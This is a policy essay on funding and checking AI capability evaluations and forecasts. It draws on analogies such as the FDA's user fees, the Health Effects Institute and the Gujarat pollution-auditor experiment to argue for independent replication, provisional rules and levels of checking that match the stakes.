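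Since 1992, American drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their trials, but a company that expects a strict review can't take its application to another agency. Companies still design and run the trials, and sponsored trials tend to favour the sponsor. The fees have also made the FDA partly dependent on the industry. Every five years, Congress renews the fee programme, along with review deadlines that the FDA negotiates with the companies. A reviewer funded this way can face pressure to work faster even if nobody asks it to be lenient.

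The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, comes closest to a reserve for replication. The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers fund it jointly, and its research and review committees are independent of these sponsors and of each other. In 1997 the agency set limits on airborne fine particles, partly because two American studies had linked them to early deaths. Critics in industry and Congress wanted the raw data, which contained personal information about thousands of people. The institute commissioned a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa to reanalyse both studies in confidence. In 2000 the team reported that the main findings held up.

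This check came after the agency had set the limits but before they cost industry much, since the agency didn't formally decide which areas exceeded them until 2004. It also convinced people on both sides, because neither the agency nor the manufacturers controlled the institute. A similar institute for AI could reanalyse METR's private records of how long individual people took on tasks, or the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November study, and publish its conclusions without releasing the data. Joint funding would be less secure than a compulsory levy, since either sponsor could threaten to stop paying.

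A company can also set up a trust that it can't revoke, as Meta did for the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on users' posts. Kalkar and colleagues note that the trust began with $130 million and that Meta has since added more. Meta can't take that money back, but it can refuse to give more. A trust from a single AI company would therefore protect an evaluator in its early years but leave it vulnerable as the money ran out.

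### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid its auditors

The best evidence that paying and assigning auditors centrally works comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories there have to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories.

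Factories in the control group chose and paid their auditors as usual. For the others, the experimenters assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, with a fixed fee high enough to cover a proper measurement. Other engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when about 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so their honesty depended on who was paying and whether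 anyone would check, and not just on their character.

An AI company whose model scores just below a safety threshold has much the same interest as a factory just below a pollution limit, so the experiment is highly relevant to capability evaluations. It is less relevant to forecasts, because nobody can yet measure what AI will do in 2029, whereas a second engineer can remeasure a chimney the next week. The experiment also changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it can't show which of them mattered most. A government that adopted central payment without the repeat measurements might get a much smaller improvement.

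The repeat measurements in Gujarat were random, whereas Kalkar and colleagues would release money from their reserve when there were documented signs of risk. A fund could use both random repeats and risk triggers. Triggers are good at catching a suspicious result, but an evaluator who makes every score slightly too favourable may never set one off. If the fund repeated one in five evaluations at random, an evaluator who did this in five reports would have a 67 per cent chance of having at least one repeated (1 − 0.8⁵). Kalkar and colleagues do want the designating body to inspect a random selection of evaluations, but reading the records may not reveal a problem that a new measurement would.

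### Should governments wait for a replication?

A government could refuse to make any binding decision on a forecast until a second team had replicated the measurements behind it. The main reason to do this is that first measurements often need correcting. METR's correction in March and Epoch AI's repair of FrontierMath, 19 months after its launch, both changed figures that people were already using. The original teams found the faults themselves, but a law that relied on the earlier figures would already have been in force. Replication also doesn't require officials to judge anyone's motives. If two teams with different funders and expectations get the same result, it matters less who paid the first one.

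The most obvious objection to replication is delay. METR's time horizon has doubled about every 130 days since 2023. If a replication took a year and the trend continued, horizons would be about seven times as long by the time it finished, and the models it had tested would be out of date. But a replication mostly tests the method. If a second team builds its own tasks and finds the same rate of growth on last year's models, the method is more trustworthy for this year's models too. A permanent second team could also measure each new model alongside METR, so governments would not have to wait a year for an answer. This would cost more than a single study, but it is a better use of a reserve than starting from scratch whenever a forecast becomes controversial.

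Experts are also scarce. When California was considering an earlier version of AB 1405 in 2025, the state's Chamber of Commerce and other opponents argued, in a California Legislature analysis, that a mandatory audit system would be premature without standards and qualified auditors. They represent businesses that would have to pay for audits, but Kalkar and colleagues, who favour such a system, also describe the supply of evaluators as small and closely connected to AI company staff. Evaluators who replicate old tests have less time to study new dangers. Governments would relieve some of this pressure by starting with reanalysis, which one competent outsider can do with public data, and replicating only the forecasts whose conclusions survive.

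Security is a harder problem because every new team with access to private tasks or an unreleased model could leak them. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the designating body check evaluators' security, restrict copying and withdraw the designation of anyone who mishandles secrets. These measures would reduce the risk but not eliminate it. A government institute such as the UK's AISI may be the only suitable second team for testing whether a model can help build a weapon. In that case, it would be important that the institute hadn't funded or designed the first test.

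The cost of waiting depends on what happens in the meantime. Let p be the chance that a forecast of danger is right, C the cost of a strict rule if the forecast is wrong, and L the harm that occurs during the delay if it is right. If the replication gives a correct answer, waiting is better on average when:

(1 − p)C > pL

A government can also impose a lighter, provisional rule while the second team works. The figures in the table are invented. The official thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the forecast is right. If unnecessary, the strict rule would cost $100 million and the provisional rule would cost $15 million. The provisional rule would prevent 60 per cent of the harm during the delay.

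| Policy | Expected loss if delay could cost $50 million | Expected loss if delay could cost $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule now | $40 million | $40 million |
| Provisional rule, then decide | $18 million | $126 million |
| Wait for the replication | $30 million | $300 million |

The provisional rule is best when the possible harm is moderate. If the possible harm is large enough, the government should impose the strict rule immediately and replicate the measurements afterwards. A general ban on acting before replication would therefore be a mistake, especially in the cases that worry people most.

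But the official gets p and L largely from forecasters, so a conflict of interest can affect this calculation too. In the $50 million case, an official choosing only between the strict rule and waiting should wait if p is 60 per cent and act if p is 70 per cent. A forecaster could reverse the decision with an exaggeration that nobody would notice. The provisional rule is much less sensitive, since the same change in p raises its expected loss only from $18 million to $18.5 million. This is a good reason to prefer provisional rules when the forecasters have a stake in the answer and the possible harm isn't extreme.

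A demand for replication can also be used to prevent any decision. A company that opposes a rule can always ask for one more study, and it may be able to pay a critic to find fault with the last one. Governments can limit this tactic by setting a deadline and stating in advance what the second team must show. If the team hasn't finished by then because a company refused access, the government should act on the evidence it has.

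The same standard has to apply to reassuring forecasts. If a government wants two independent measurements before it restricts AI companies, it should want two before it relaxes a restriction because someone forecasts slow progress. Otherwise the side that prefers the present rules will have the easier task.

### Provisional rules and checks that match the stakes

Illinois and Connecticut already have parts of a provisional system. Illinois has its yearly report, and Connecticut will get an evaluation of its pilot before deciding whether to keep it. Neither guarantees a correction. The Illinois legislature can ignore the agency's recommendations, in which case the Act stays in force. If a rule expires unless it is renewed, lawmakers have to look at the evidence again, but a company can defeat the rule by delaying the vote. Automatic expiry makes more sense for a burdensome restriction than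 for a duty to report incidents, which does little harm if it continues for too long.

A review date alone may also be too slow for AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that audit findings should lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, and forecasts could lapse in the same way. A ministry that relied on a trend would write down what would prompt a review, such as two new models in a row outside the forecast's range, or a correction that moved the central date by more than six months. It should do this before seeing the new results, because officials who have already announced a policy have a stake in the forecast too.

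*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes four levels of assurance for audits. Audits at the lowest level rely heavily on the company's own information, while those at the highest could rule out serious deception by the company. It recommends the lowest level as a starting point for advanced AI in general and the second-lowest for the leading companies. The two highest aren't yet feasible. A government could similarly grade its checks on forecasts by how easily it could reverse the decision and how much harm a mistake would do.

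| Use of the forecast | Checks before the decision | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Background for a briefing or a planning exercise | Declared interests, and the full range of reasonable results | The forecaster |
| A rule or grant that is cheap to reverse | The same, plus a reanalysis by someone with no stake in the result | The government |
| A costly rule that is hard to reverse | The same, plus replication by a separately funded team, with a provisional rule in the meantime if needed | AI companies, through a levy |
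| An emergency with a credible risk of severe harm | Declared interests and a rapid second opinion, with replication after the decision | The levy's reserve |

A forecast can move between these rows when its use changes. Illinois's duty to publish a safety framework would belong in the second row, because the state could repeal it without much loss. If another state used the same computing threshold to ban the training of larger models, the threshold would need the checks in the third row. Officials who cite an existing threshold as a precedent could easily miss this and treat an untested number as reliable because another legislature has used it.

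Emergency rules are the easiest to abuse. A company could use one to stop a competitor's model, and a campaign group could use one to skip a check that its forecast might fail. An emergency rule should therefore expire within a few months unless the replication supports the forecast behind it. The government should choose the second team and publish the forecaster's interests on the day it announces the rule, while people can still object.
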